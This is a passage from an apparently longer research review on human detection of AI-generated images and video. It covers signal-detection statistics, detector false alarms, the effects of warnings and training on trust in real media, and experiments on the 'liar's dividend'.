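Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of nature, historical scenes and film-like scenes. Half were real. Participants weren't told the share, but they had to label each clip "real" or "AI-generated" after watching it, so they knew some might be fake. They could replay a clip as often as they liked.

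Participants recognized 64 percent of the real clips. They caught 79 percent of the AI clips that LTX Video had animated from a still image, 49 percent of those in which Wan VACE had extended the edges of real footage, and 43 percent of those that Google's Veo 3 had generated entirely from a written prompt. Each method used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the model. The three groups were equally large, so the overall hit rate was 57 percent. With a false alarm rate of 36 percent, that gives a d′ of 0.54. For the Veo 3 clips alone, d′ was about 0.18.

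A larger test produced similar figures. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, recruited 973 American adults in November 2025 and told them they would judge whether each of 18 short videos came from AI or a human. Nine were everyday scenes the team generated with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right about 63.5 percent of the human-made videos and 61.5 percent of the AI ones, and their average d′ was 0.66. The team chose the videos after pilot-testing their difficulty, so a different selection could have given different percentages.

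In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), forty people each judged 20 five-second clips of events such as a lit match going into a glass of water. Half the clips were real and half were generated by Veo 3.1, and people judged 66.4 percent correctly. The paper is inconsistent about which error was more common. In the text, AI clips taken for real made up 18.1 percent of all judgments and real clips taken for AI made up 15.5 percent, but a figure caption has the opposite order. The d′ is about 0.85 either way, but the false alarm rate (the share of real clips taken for AI) is 31 percent using the text's figures and 36 percent if they are swapped.

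### One calculation in full

In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 participants aged 21 to 40 each watched two real and two deepfake videos of public figures, with sound, and judged whether each was real or fake. The deepfakes came from YouTube and other public sources, and used face swaps, altered lip movements and transferred expressions. Participants correctly identified deepfakes in 282 of 390 judgments and called real videos fake in 82 of 390.

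H = 282/390 = 0.723, so z(H) = 0.59

F = 82/390 = 0.210, so z(F) = −0.81

d′ = 0.59 − (−0.81) = 1.40

c = −½ × (0.59 − 0.81) = 0.11

With authentic items centered on 0, the threshold x∗ is c + d′/2, or about 0.81. The small positive c means people lean slightly toward answering "real".

This d′ is about twice what Xue and colleagues found, but the two tests differ greatly. Chen and Goh's participants could hear the speakers and may have known how they talk and what they believe, while viewers of a stranger's silent clip of a kitchen have none of these cues. Face swaps also leave different traces from fully generated scenes.

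### Faces, photographs and a lecture

Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is this real?*, ran two studies at the University of Florida. In one, 2,203 students rated 200 faces on a scale from fake to real. Half the faces came from StyleGAN2, an older generator, and the researchers had removed those with visible flaws. Students identified 31 percent of the fake faces as fake but also called 33 percent of the real ones fake, so they did no better than chance (d′ of about zero). In the other study, 1,901 students rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them deepfakes from a collection made for a detection contest. They correctly identified 75 percent of the real videos and 50 percent of the fakes (d′ of 0.67).

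Newer images were just as hard to tell from real photographs in a web test by Pavão (2025), reported in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. The 165 users judged sets of 20 images drawn from 120, answering "real" or "AI". Pavão made the AI images by giving Midjourney v7 the captions of real photographs of men and women, running each prompt several times and keeping the most convincing result. Users recognized 55.8 percent of the real photographs and 51.8 percent of the AI images, which works out to a d′ of 0.19.

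People have done far better with other pictures. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, people were about 85 percent accurate overall, scoring 88.9 percent on images from Google's Imagen 3 and 80.4 percent on images from ChatGPT. People in their twenties scored 88.5 percent and those in their forties 80.5 percent. *What you see is not what you get anymore* mentions a test in which 50,444 participants recognized 76 percent of the synthetic photographs and 74 percent of the authentic ones. Part of the gap is probably because Pavão set out to test the hardest cases.

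In all these experiments, people knew that they were looking for fakes. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, asked people whether a video had been "digitally altered" only after they had watched it. In September 2023, 365 American adults each watched one seven-minute lecture about viruses, either the original recording or a version with an AI face, an AI voice or both. Of those who saw the original, 14 percent said it had been altered, 39 percent didn't know and 47 percent said it hadn't. Of those who saw the version with both an AI face and voice, 54 percent said it had been altered and 28 percent didn't know.

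If only "yes" answers count as judging a video fake, d′ is 1.18 and c is 0.49, a clear lean toward "real". If undecided viewers are left out, d′ is about 1.4 and the lean almost disappears. Each person saw only one video, so these figures compare groups and are weak evidence of any one viewer's ability. The AI face came from a low-resolution tool that newer generators have far surpassed.

### Footage of crises

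*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people distinguish real crisis footage from AI-generated video. The researchers collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, then had nine generators produce fake continuations from each clip's first frame and a written description. Twenty reviewers labeled the clips "real", "uncertain" or "generated" without knowing where each came from. They labeled real footage "generated" 22.8 percent of the time and "uncertain" another 5.3 percent.

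The reviewers caught 60.3 percent of the fakes overall. They caught 75.8 percent from the easiest generator to spot and 40.7 percent from the hardest, Seedance 2.0. The real clips were the same throughout, so the choice of generator alone lowered d′, a measure of how well reviewers told real clips from fakes, from 1.45 to 0.51. Liang and colleagues found 633 generated clips that fooled all five reviewers who judged them.

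The table compares the experiments. Xue and colleagues report d′ and c, and the other values are calculated from the published percentages or counts. A positive c means that participants leaned toward answering "real".

| Experiment | Material | Share synthetic | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent clips, three generators | 50% | 57% | 36% | 0.54 | 0.09 |
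| Xue and colleagues | Silent everyday scenes | 50% | 62% | 37% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Shi and colleagues | Physical events | 50% | 64% or 69% | 31% or 36% | 0.85 | 0.07 or −0.07 |
| Chen and Goh | Public figures, with sound | 50% | 72% | 21% | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis footage | 90% | 60% | 23% | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | Faces | 50% | 31% | 33% | −0.06 | 0.47 |
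| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues | People talking | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Pavão | Photographs of people | About 50% | 52% | 44% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | Lecture with AI face and voice | One video each | 54% | 14% | 1.18 | 0.49 |

### Do viewers lean toward "AI" or toward "real"?

Viewers in these tests tended to answer "real" or showed little bias. Sarfraz and colleagues interpret their own results as a consistent bias toward assuming that clips are synthetic, because participants called 36 percent of the real clips AI. But participants also mistook 43 percent of the AI clips for real, so fewer than half of all their answers were "AI". The claim seems to fit only the nature scenes, where participants called about 52 percent of the real footage AI.

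A lean toward "real" may also reflect the quality of the fakes more than the habits of the viewers. The measure c is the distance between the viewers' cutoff for answering "fake" and the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint moves when fakes improve. *VideoForensicsHQ* (2020) shows the effect. Its 61 participants called 15 percent of the unmodified videos fake. They caught 85.7 percent of the fakes from an earlier collection but only 34.2 percent of the better ones that the researchers had made. With the better fakes, d′ falls from 2.10 to 0.63 and c rises from about zero to 0.72, although the same people were judging the same real videos.

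Newer fakes have a similar effect. *DF26* (2026) used recent generators to make videos of public speaking. People caught fewer of these fakes than of those in two older collections, but did about equally well on real videos. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* likewise found that paid online workers rarely called authentic videos manipulated but missed many manipulations. For someone whose real footage is in doubt, the false alarm rate (how often people call real videos fake) is therefore a better guide than the response bias measure c.

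The rate at which people rejected real media as fake ranges from 14 to 44 percent in the table, and no single cause explains the spread. Sarfraz and colleagues suggest that people doubt real clips once they know AI may be present. The lowest rate fits this explanation, since it came from viewers who learned only after watching that they would be asked whether the clips were real, but they could also answer "I don't know". Participants in the portrait test knew their task in advance and rejected real photographs at an equally low rate. The Florida students rejected real videos less often than real faces, but different students judged each kind.

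*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes research on a special case, older face generators, in which people judged some AI faces to be human more often than they did real ones. Someone who relies on how human such faces look will do worse than chance. According to the paper, results are likely to change as people see more AI images and learn new signs to look for.

The share of fakes influenced reviewers less than the formula for the best threshold would suggest. About nine in ten of the clips in Liang and colleagues' collection were fake. A reviewer who knew this and wanted only to minimize errors would have called about 95 percent of the real footage generated, but the actual reviewers did so for 23 percent. Similarly, viewers in Groh and colleagues' experiment who saw mostly fabricated speeches were still reluctant to call speeches fabricated.

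### How sure people are

On average, participants in the study by Xue and colleagues predicted beforehand that they would get 61.9 percent right, and they got 62.5 percent. They overestimated their rank among American adults by about 13 percentile points. Individual predictions of scores were much less accurate than the averages. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59 percent right and got 45, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64 and got 82. Some of this pattern is chance, because luck affects a score on 18 videos but not a prediction made beforehand.

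People's confidence in a judgment is some guide to whether it is right. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 200 people rated 60 videos each and were clearly surer when they were right than when they were wrong. But what they said about their ability before the test did not predict how well they did. Chen and Goh's participants were equally confident about real videos and deepfakes, although they made more mistakes on the deepfakes.

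In lie-detection research, trained investigators were more suspicious and more confident. With synthetic video, overconfidence instead goes with believing a video is real. Postiglione and colleagues found that people were overconfident when they called a video real and underconfident when they called it fake. Xue and colleagues found that overconfident people were more inclined to call videos human-made and more willing to share the ones they thought were human-made. Neither result shows that confidence causes belief, and neither covers people who comment "AI" under every video.

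### What makes real footage look fake

After the test by Shi and colleagues, 25 of the 40 participants said they had looked for specific errors, such as objects that defy physics. The other 15 described a general impression, for example that "everything looks too perfect". Professional footage can easily give that impression. Perfection may also explain why people doubted real landscapes in *Synthetic Realities*, since Sarfraz and colleagues note that AI often generates pristine ones.

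Poor quality can raise suspicion too. In another experiment by Wegmann and colleagues, 63 percent of viewers said that a real recording had been altered when a faint second image covered the picture, and 41 percent said so when the sound ran a second late. These viewers were technically right, because the researchers had changed the recordings, but the researchers had not used AI. A bad connection can also make sound lag, and a viewer who takes the lag for a sign of AI will reject a real video.

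*AI Images vs. Real Photographs* describes details that some participants took as evidence of a genuine photograph and others as signs of AI. Chen and Goh found a hint that people judge real videos better when they use sound and background knowledge as well as sight. Participants who relied only on sight were right about roughly one of eight real videos, while those who used all three did much better, but eight judgments are too few to establish this.

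Chen and Goh also list accuracy for each sign, such as 41 percent on real videos for people who looked at production quality. These figures are hard to interpret because the statistical tests include all 195 participants for every sign, even though people could choose which signs to report. A low figure may partly mean that few people used the sign.

### What automated detectors get wrong

Software sometimes does much better than people. One program in the Florida study recognized 97 percent of both real and fake faces, while students were guessing. With video, people did better than software. A program called FaceForensics, which its creators had not trained on videos from the test collection, caught 83 percent of the deepfakes but also called 86 percent of the real videos fake. Brian Cahill, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures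 better than humans* that people did better on video because it offers more cues.

Postiglione and colleagues compared people with 95 detectors. On a standard collection of deepfakes, people averaged 74 percent and detectors 61. On videos that volunteers had filmed at home, often with phones, people averaged 78 percent and detectors 54. The researchers also combined the judgments within each group. The people's combined verdict was confidently wrong on 27 videos, 22 of them deepfakes that they took for real. The detectors' combined verdict was confidently wrong on eight, all of them real videos.

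Detectors did worse on noisier footage in both collections. Darkness itself did not seem to hurt their performance, since they did slightly worse on brighter home videos and brightness made no difference in the other collection. But phone footage shot in the dark tends to be noisy, so detectors may still struggle with it.

A detector's advertised false alarm rate may not hold for real video outside its test collection. *Where the Real Clips Came From* (2026) set detectors to flag 5 percent of the real clips in their own test collections, then ran them on six public collections of real video. Every detector flagged at least 15 percent of the clips in at least one collection. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips are fake, and a detector catches 40 of them but also flags 15 percent of the real ones. It will flag about 143 real clips, so only about one flag in five will be correct.

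Compression can also make detectors mistake fake clips for real ones. Liang and colleagues processed clips roughly as social media might, by re-encoding them, halving their resolution, lowering the frame rate and adding a news-style badge. Five versions of detectors built on AI language models caught 46 percent of the fakes before this processing and 1.4 percent afterwards. They also identified nearly all the real clips correctly afterwards, but only because they labelled almost every clip real. A detector's verdict on a reposted video may therefore depend more on how the file was processed than on whether the video is real.

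### From the laboratory to the feed

Asking people whether a clip is real or AI-generated changes how they watch it. Shi and colleagues tracked participants' eyes, first while they watched clips in order to describe them and later while they looked for signs of AI. In one generated clip, a balloon bursts while a stick beside it turns into two. Participants looked mostly at the balloon during the first task and more at the stick when looking for AI. The AI task always came second, so practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference. Someone scrolling through a feed watches more as participants did in the first task, and may never notice the stick.

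Viewing time also differs between experiments and social media feeds. Pavão's users spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each image, longer than people spend when scrolling. Their quick answers were close to random, while slower ones were more often right. On the other hand, a feed shows captions, account names and comments, which most experiments remove. Researchers have also run such tests with legal exhibits, as in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where the setting differs from both a feed and a typical experiment.

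The most important caveat in applying these results is that half the items were fake. If Xue and colleagues' participants judged a stream like the Instagram search results, where about 5 percent of items were AI, at the same hit and false alarm rates, they would reject about 347 of 950 real clips and catch about 31 of 50 fakes. Only about one rejection in twelve would be correct. People who scroll without asking whether each clip is real would reject fewer real clips, but people who have come to ask this about everything might reject as many.

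One experiment more closely resembled a social media feed. In *seeing is not believing*, 100 people watched a series of videos. For some of them, the videos were AI-generated and clearly disclosed as such. Everyone then watched videos made by humans. Those who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about the real ones and less confidence in their judgments. Because all the later videos were real, the experiment can't show whether the extra doubt would also help people catch fakes.

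## What warnings and training do to judgments of real media

People who have just watched AI videos doubt the next real one more, and a warning about AI fakes may have the same effect on its own. Such warnings are common. A March 2021 search of five popular American news sites found 11,700 articles mentioning deepfakes, and 62.5 percent of them used a word such as "threat", "danger" or "risk", according to *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022). The count is rough because the search also picked up irrelevant articles.

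A warning or a training course can make people better at telling fake media from real media, or merely more willing to call any item fake. People catch more fakes either way, so only experiments that include real items can show which has happened.

### Warnings that fakes exist

Ternovski and colleagues tested a typical warning on Americans in two online experiments in 2020. In the first, 1,396 people watched an actor posing as a politician promise to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a face-swapped version. A random half of each group also saw a notice above the video saying that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which could make people appear to say things they had never said. The notice did not call this video fake or explain how to tell.

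Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to 3. The notice raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording. Participants couldn't tell the two versions apart with or without the notice.

The second experiment used only a real video, a 2002 clip in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. All 1,925 participants knew he was a Republican. The notice raised the share who called the clip a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. It also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who marked as true that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

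These are large effects for two sentences of text, but the notice sat directly above the video, so viewers could reasonably take it as a hint about that video. Someone who heard the same words on the news a week earlier would have less reason to suspect a particular video. Both clips were also surprising, which probably made a fake seem more likely. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how quickly the effect fades, and they caution that other ways of informing people might not have the same effect.

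In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested a warning given separately from the items people judged. In November 2023 they divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a false story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a video on making art with the same tools, and the third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight headlines with pictures, of which four were genuine and four were false and made with AI, and said whether each event had occurred.

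People who had watched the disinformation video were more likely to call news items false (odds ratio 1.16). Someone who would otherwise have called half the items false would call about 54 percent false. The increase was similar for genuine and false items, and people did not get better at telling them apart. Sensitivity (d′) was 0.12 for people who saw no video and 0.14 for those who saw the disinformation video, so both groups were close to guessing.

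This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the first two experiments. The effect appeared in a regression on about 7,200 answers that did not account for each person having given eight of them. When Tulin and colleagues calculated c for each person, the average was −0.07 without a video and −0.22 after the disinformation video, a shift toward "false", but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The art video's effect fell in between, and the researchers could not distinguish it from either no effect or the effect of the disinformation video. Most people who watched the disinformation video wrote that it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore", so it may have changed their mood more than their answers.

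### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage

Measures against false news can have the same side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. On a mock Facebook site, participants saw posts containing a fact-check, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of two false claims and three true ones on a four-point scale. The researchers tested a conventional version of each kind of post and one they had redesigned to provoke less doubt.

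The posts tended to lower belief in both false and true claims. In the United States, fact-checks lowered the ratings of false claims by about 0.36 points. Conventional news coverage of misinformation lowered them by only 0.14, and lowered the ratings of true claims by 0.13. For a reader whose news is 95 percent accurate, that coverage does far more harm than good. Only the American fact-checks made people better at telling true claims from false ones, and in Poland conventional news coverage made them worse.

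The redesigned posts did no better than the conventional ones. The conventional literacy tips, which teach people to spot misinformation, did not significantly lower belief in true claims in either the United States or Poland, so the general finding fits them less well than news coverage. None of the effects was statistically significant in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. In the United States, the only country with a follow-up, all the effects had disappeared a week later. A single post therefore seems to do little lasting harm, but people who follow the news see many such posts. Tulin and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings may explain why even the Canadians who saw no video leaned slightly toward calling news false.

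### Do inoculation games teach judgment or doubt?

Psychological inoculation exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation so that they will recognize it later. In the game *Bad News*, players act as someone who spreads misinformation. Researchers usually tested this game and a similar one, *Go Viral!*, by having people rate true and fake news before and after playing, and often compared them with people who had played an unrelated game.

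In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed such experiments using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, as Gehle and colleagues did. An ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each point on a rating scale. A game that only makes people harsher moves their answers along the same curve, while a game that makes them better judges raises the whole curve, because they catch more fakes at every false alarm rate.

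Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not make players better at telling them apart. Players answered "false" more often for all the news. Four research teams later repeated an earlier experiment on *Bad News* with more true tweets. Players believed false tweets less, but their belief in true tweets fell by the same or almost the same amount.

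Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from their 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. In their analysis, both games and videos improved discrimination "without inducing response bias". Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the first reanalysis covered just eight studies. The larger number favors the reply only if the true and fake items in its experiments were comparable, which was the condition that mattered in the first reanalysis. Two of the reply's five authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, have helped develop inoculation.

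The dispute is still open, and what researchers add to the game may matter as much as the game itself. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that adding exercises with feedback improved people's discernment. In another trial, inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when the researchers also reminded people to think about accuracy.

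### Teaching people what to look for

The strongest evidence that training can help comes from images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five kinds of training with no training in a sample of 1,200 Americans. One group read tips on common errors, such as merged fingers, impossible shadows and skin that looks too perfect. Another read the same tips with an example image for each. A third looked for the errors in a timed game. The fourth judged ten images, half of them real, and learned after each whether they were right. The fifth read a short explanation of how image generators work.

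Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten fake and five real. Geissler and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 600 other people. The table shows the average percentage of images each group judged correctly and the d′ calculated from those averages.

| Training | Fakes, first sample | Real, first sample | d′ | Fakes, second sample | Real, second sample | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 1.28 | 68% | 83% | 1.45 |
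| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 1.44 | 80% | 78% | 1.59 |
| Tips with example images | 74% | 80% | 1.49 | 81% | 83% | 1.84 |
| Timed game | 66% | 81% | 1.30 | 78% | 75% | 1.43 |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 1.26 | 69% | 85% | 1.54 |
| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 1.37 | 72% | 80% | 1.43 |

Tips with example images raised d′ in both samples, so they helped people tell fake images from real ones and didn't only make them more suspicious. In the second sample, people who played the timed game caught nine percentage points more fakes than the untrained group, so the game would have seemed to work in a test with only fake images. But they also recognized about eight points fewer real images, and their d′ was no higher.

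Geissler and colleagues conclude that their training did not make people more skeptical of real images, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Their equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is small enough to ignore, was inconclusive for real images. In the first sample, people who saw the tips with examples scored four points lower than the untrained group at recognizing real images, with a margin of error from one point higher to nine points lower.

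A loss that small can matter if fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images in a feed are fake, as in the Instagram search results. Catching 13 percentage points more of them, as in the first sample, would mean catching six or seven more fakes. Wrongly rejecting another 0.7 percent of the 950 real images would cancel that gain if both errors are equally bad. Five real images per person are too few to detect such a small change.

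The gains also faded in the first sample, where no trained group was significantly better than the untrained one at recognizing fakes two weeks later. In the second sample, people who had seen the example images still caught about nine percentage points more of the fakes after two weeks, but they recognized three points fewer of the real images.

Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, ran an experiment with Americans that compared a bare warning, tips on spotting deepfakes, and both together. The tips improved detection, but a week later accuracy was still high in all the groups, so it is hard to attribute the lasting accuracy to the tips. People can also get better at spotting deepfakes and still doubt real videos more, as Geissler's game players did.

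### Teaching how false claims persuade

People can learn to recognize the persuasive techniques used in false claims instead of flaws in images. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified these techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 percent of the claims. The researchers turned their findings into a briefing that also reminded readers that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false.

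One study tested a briefing on 749 American adults, who rated how believable 20 written claims were on a seven-point scale. Seven claims were true, and AI had written the 13 false ones. Some participants got the full briefing, and others got part of it, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing. The full briefing widened the gap between the ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points on claims about unfamiliar topics and by 0.04 on familiar ones. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups.

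This is better evidence that training need not harm belief in true information, because Guo and colleagues decided in advance what range of change they would count as no change, and the result fell within it. The evidence that the briefing helps is weaker. Participants reported how familiar they were with each topic only after reading the briefing, which could have affected their answers. Of the people who got a briefing on persuasion, 85 percent finished the experiment, compared with 92 percent of the others, so those who stayed in that group may have been more motivated.

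Guo and colleagues also gave the briefing to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it rate claims as 50 simulated Americans. The gap widened by 1.29 points, more than five times as much as among real people, and the belief rating for true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69. These results show how a briefing can help a model screen claims, but they are a poor guide to its effect on people. When another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given the techniques without the reminder, its ratings fell for true claims but not for false ones, a harmful effect that the researchers did not detect in people.

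A briefing on persuasion offers little help with a silent clip of an explosion, which makes no argument. Tips encouraging trust in reliable news made Americans accept more true stories, but they offer little help with such a clip either. Tulin and colleagues describe these tips as reassuring people that most news stories are reliable, especially when the headlines are informative and credible. The tips may help established outlets, but they are hard to apply to an unknown witness's video because it has no headline.

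### Why some training only breeds doubt

The warnings that increased doubt about everything told people that fakes exist and could be convincing, but not how to recognize one. That message can make viewers think fakes are more common, and so lower their threshold for judging an item fake. Specific cues can raise d′, the ability to tell real items from fake ones, by giving viewers something to look for in the item itself.

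Cues become outdated, though, and some real items match them. One of Geissler's tips is that people in fake images often have missing, extra or merged fingers. Anyone who applied this tip to the real frame of Netanyahu's press briefing would have called the frame AI-generated. Such training can therefore make people more sensitive to one year's fakes but less sensitive to the next year's.

Including real items in training may keep people from becoming too suspicious. Geissler and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and others in which training on the flaws of AI-generated faces made people more likely to call any face synthetic. Chen's team thought this was probably because the training included no real faces. In Geissler's own experiments, the practice with feedback was the only training that included real images, and in both samples people who did it recognized real images at least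 as well as the untrained group. But they did not catch significantly more fakes. Ten images may have been too few to learn from, so feedback looks promising when given after inoculation games but is unproven for images.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Hoes's participants rated three true claims, Geissler's judged five real images, and Guo's rated seven true claims. With so few items, a real loss of trust can easily look like chance. And if the false items are much cruder than the ones people usually see, almost any increase in suspicion will look like better judgment.

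### When people know a video is fake

In the examples so far, a fake does no harm once the viewer recognizes it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether this is true in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first, participants watched a deepfake in which a fictional official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. A notice beforehand said that this video had been identified as a deepfake. A comparison group saw a version in which background noise covered the confession.

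On a scale from −3 to 3, people who had seen the warning and the deepfake rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, while the comparison group averaged −0.40. Of the 75 people warned, 52 said afterwards that they believed the video was fake. These 52 also averaged 0.87, and 28 of them cited the video's content as a reason for thinking him guilty. In the third experiment, which used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, half of the 30 people who knew the video was fake still relied on it.

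One explanation is that the story was fictional. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may not have known how to treat a fake video within an invented story, and people routinely judge film characters guilty without thinking the film is real. Outside an experiment, viewers may also know things about a politician that contradict a fake. Yet people sometimes accept a false image as a true account, as the Reddit user did with the backpack photograph from Minab.

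*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. A deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but not to the level of people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that the witness had past fraud convictions, but the warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect. People who saw the warning also rated the voiceover introducing the witness as less reliable, so their doubt spread to information the warning had not mentioned.

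Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment also tested warnings on a real recording of Carter's confession. A general notice that deepfakes exist did not make people significantly more likely to call the recording fake, but it lowered their average rating of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49. Asking participants only whether the recording was real or fake would have missed this effect, so the false alarm rate can understate the harm a warning does. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings about deepfakes.

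When they falsely told people that the real recording was a deepfake, the rating fell to 1.29, still well above the −0.29 among people who could not hear the confession. The false warning removed about a third of the real confession's effect, and the true warning on the deepfake removed a little under two thirds, but that difference could be due to chance. Calling a video fake reduces its influence but does not eliminate it, whether or not the video is real.

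## Whether false claims of AI fakery pay

In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, researchers falsely called a real confession a deepfake. A politician who says the same about a damaging video has an obvious motive to lie, so viewers might ignore the claim. Chesney and Citron, who called the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend", expected them to work anyway. Two research teams have since tested this prediction, and their results on video seem to conflict.

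### How crying "fake" could help

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes two strategies, one of which is to raise uncertainty about the facts. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, replied that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. He did not have to prove that any particular picture was fake. Voters who want to get the facts right become less sure that the event happened, so they have less reason to think badly of the politician.

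The other strategy is to rally supporters against opponents. According to Schiff and colleagues, Jim Fouts, an American mayor, accused his opponents of releasing "phony" tapes of him making derogatory remarks, although experts had confirmed the tapes were authentic. Such a claim gives supporters a reason to stay loyal. Some may believe it, while others may repeat it only to show which side they are on.

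The uncertainty strategy encourages blanket suspicion because it makes people more willing to call anything fake. The rallying strategy only requires myside bias, which makes people more willing to call something fake when it damages their own side. Schiff and colleagues therefore expected uncertainty to work best on independents and rallying to work best on members of the politician's own party. Neither strategy needs AI, and both examples come from 2017.

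### Five experiments with written reports and videos

Between February 2021 and November 2022, Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most read about it, but in two experiments some watched a clip of about ten seconds.

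In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a statement in which the politician claimed misinformation, worded either to raise uncertainty or to rally supporters. The researchers wrote these statements, modeling them on real ones, and told participants so at the end. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one measure of support.

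The claims increased support for the politician when made in response to written reports. Averaged across the experiments, the uncertainty statement raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the rallying statement raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read the report and saw no response disagreed that they would support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a claim of misinformation. The rallying statement raised support in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations among members of the politician's own party and 0.17 among members of the opposing one.

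The claims mostly failed against video. The uncertainty statement had no significant effect in either experiment. The rallying statement had none in 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the change. The later experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and it used a different pool of participants. The share of people who had not heard of deepfakes had also fallen from 22 to 8 percent. Chesney and Citron predicted that awareness would make denials more believable, but the uncertainty statement, which relies most directly on awareness, still didn't work against video.

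The difference between the text and video results may come partly from the wording of the denials. The politician responded to a written report by denying the story and calling it misinformation, but responded to a video by calling the clip a deepfake, which implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one. The large gains for text are therefore evidence about calling a story "fake news", and only the weak results for video directly test a claim of AI fakery.

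### Do people believe the denial?

People can go on supporting a politician without believing the denial. In most of the experiments, the claims did not significantly change belief in the scandal, but the researchers came to think their question was ambiguous, because a respondent who agreed that "the story" was true might have meant the scandal or the politician's version of it. In the last experiment, they quoted the remark and asked whether the politician had really made it. Of the people who saw no response from the politician, 44 percent believed he or she had, compared with 36 percent of those who saw the uncertainty statement and 35 percent of those who saw the rallying one.

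That amounts to about eight or nine fewer believers in every 100 people. Those who believed the denial also tended to support the politician more, but the belief may not have caused the support, because people who already like a politician are readier to believe the denial. Schiff and colleagues add that a claim of misinformation may also win support without changing anyone's mind about what happened, for example by making a politician look willing to challenge the media.

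All the scandals were real, so the experiments can't show whether people distinguish a false denial from a true one. Schiff and colleagues point out that a politician who is the victim of an actual deepfake may also find it hard to convince people. Believing video despite denials protects viewers from liars but also leaves innocent people unable to clear their names.

### Apologies, plain denials and fact-checks

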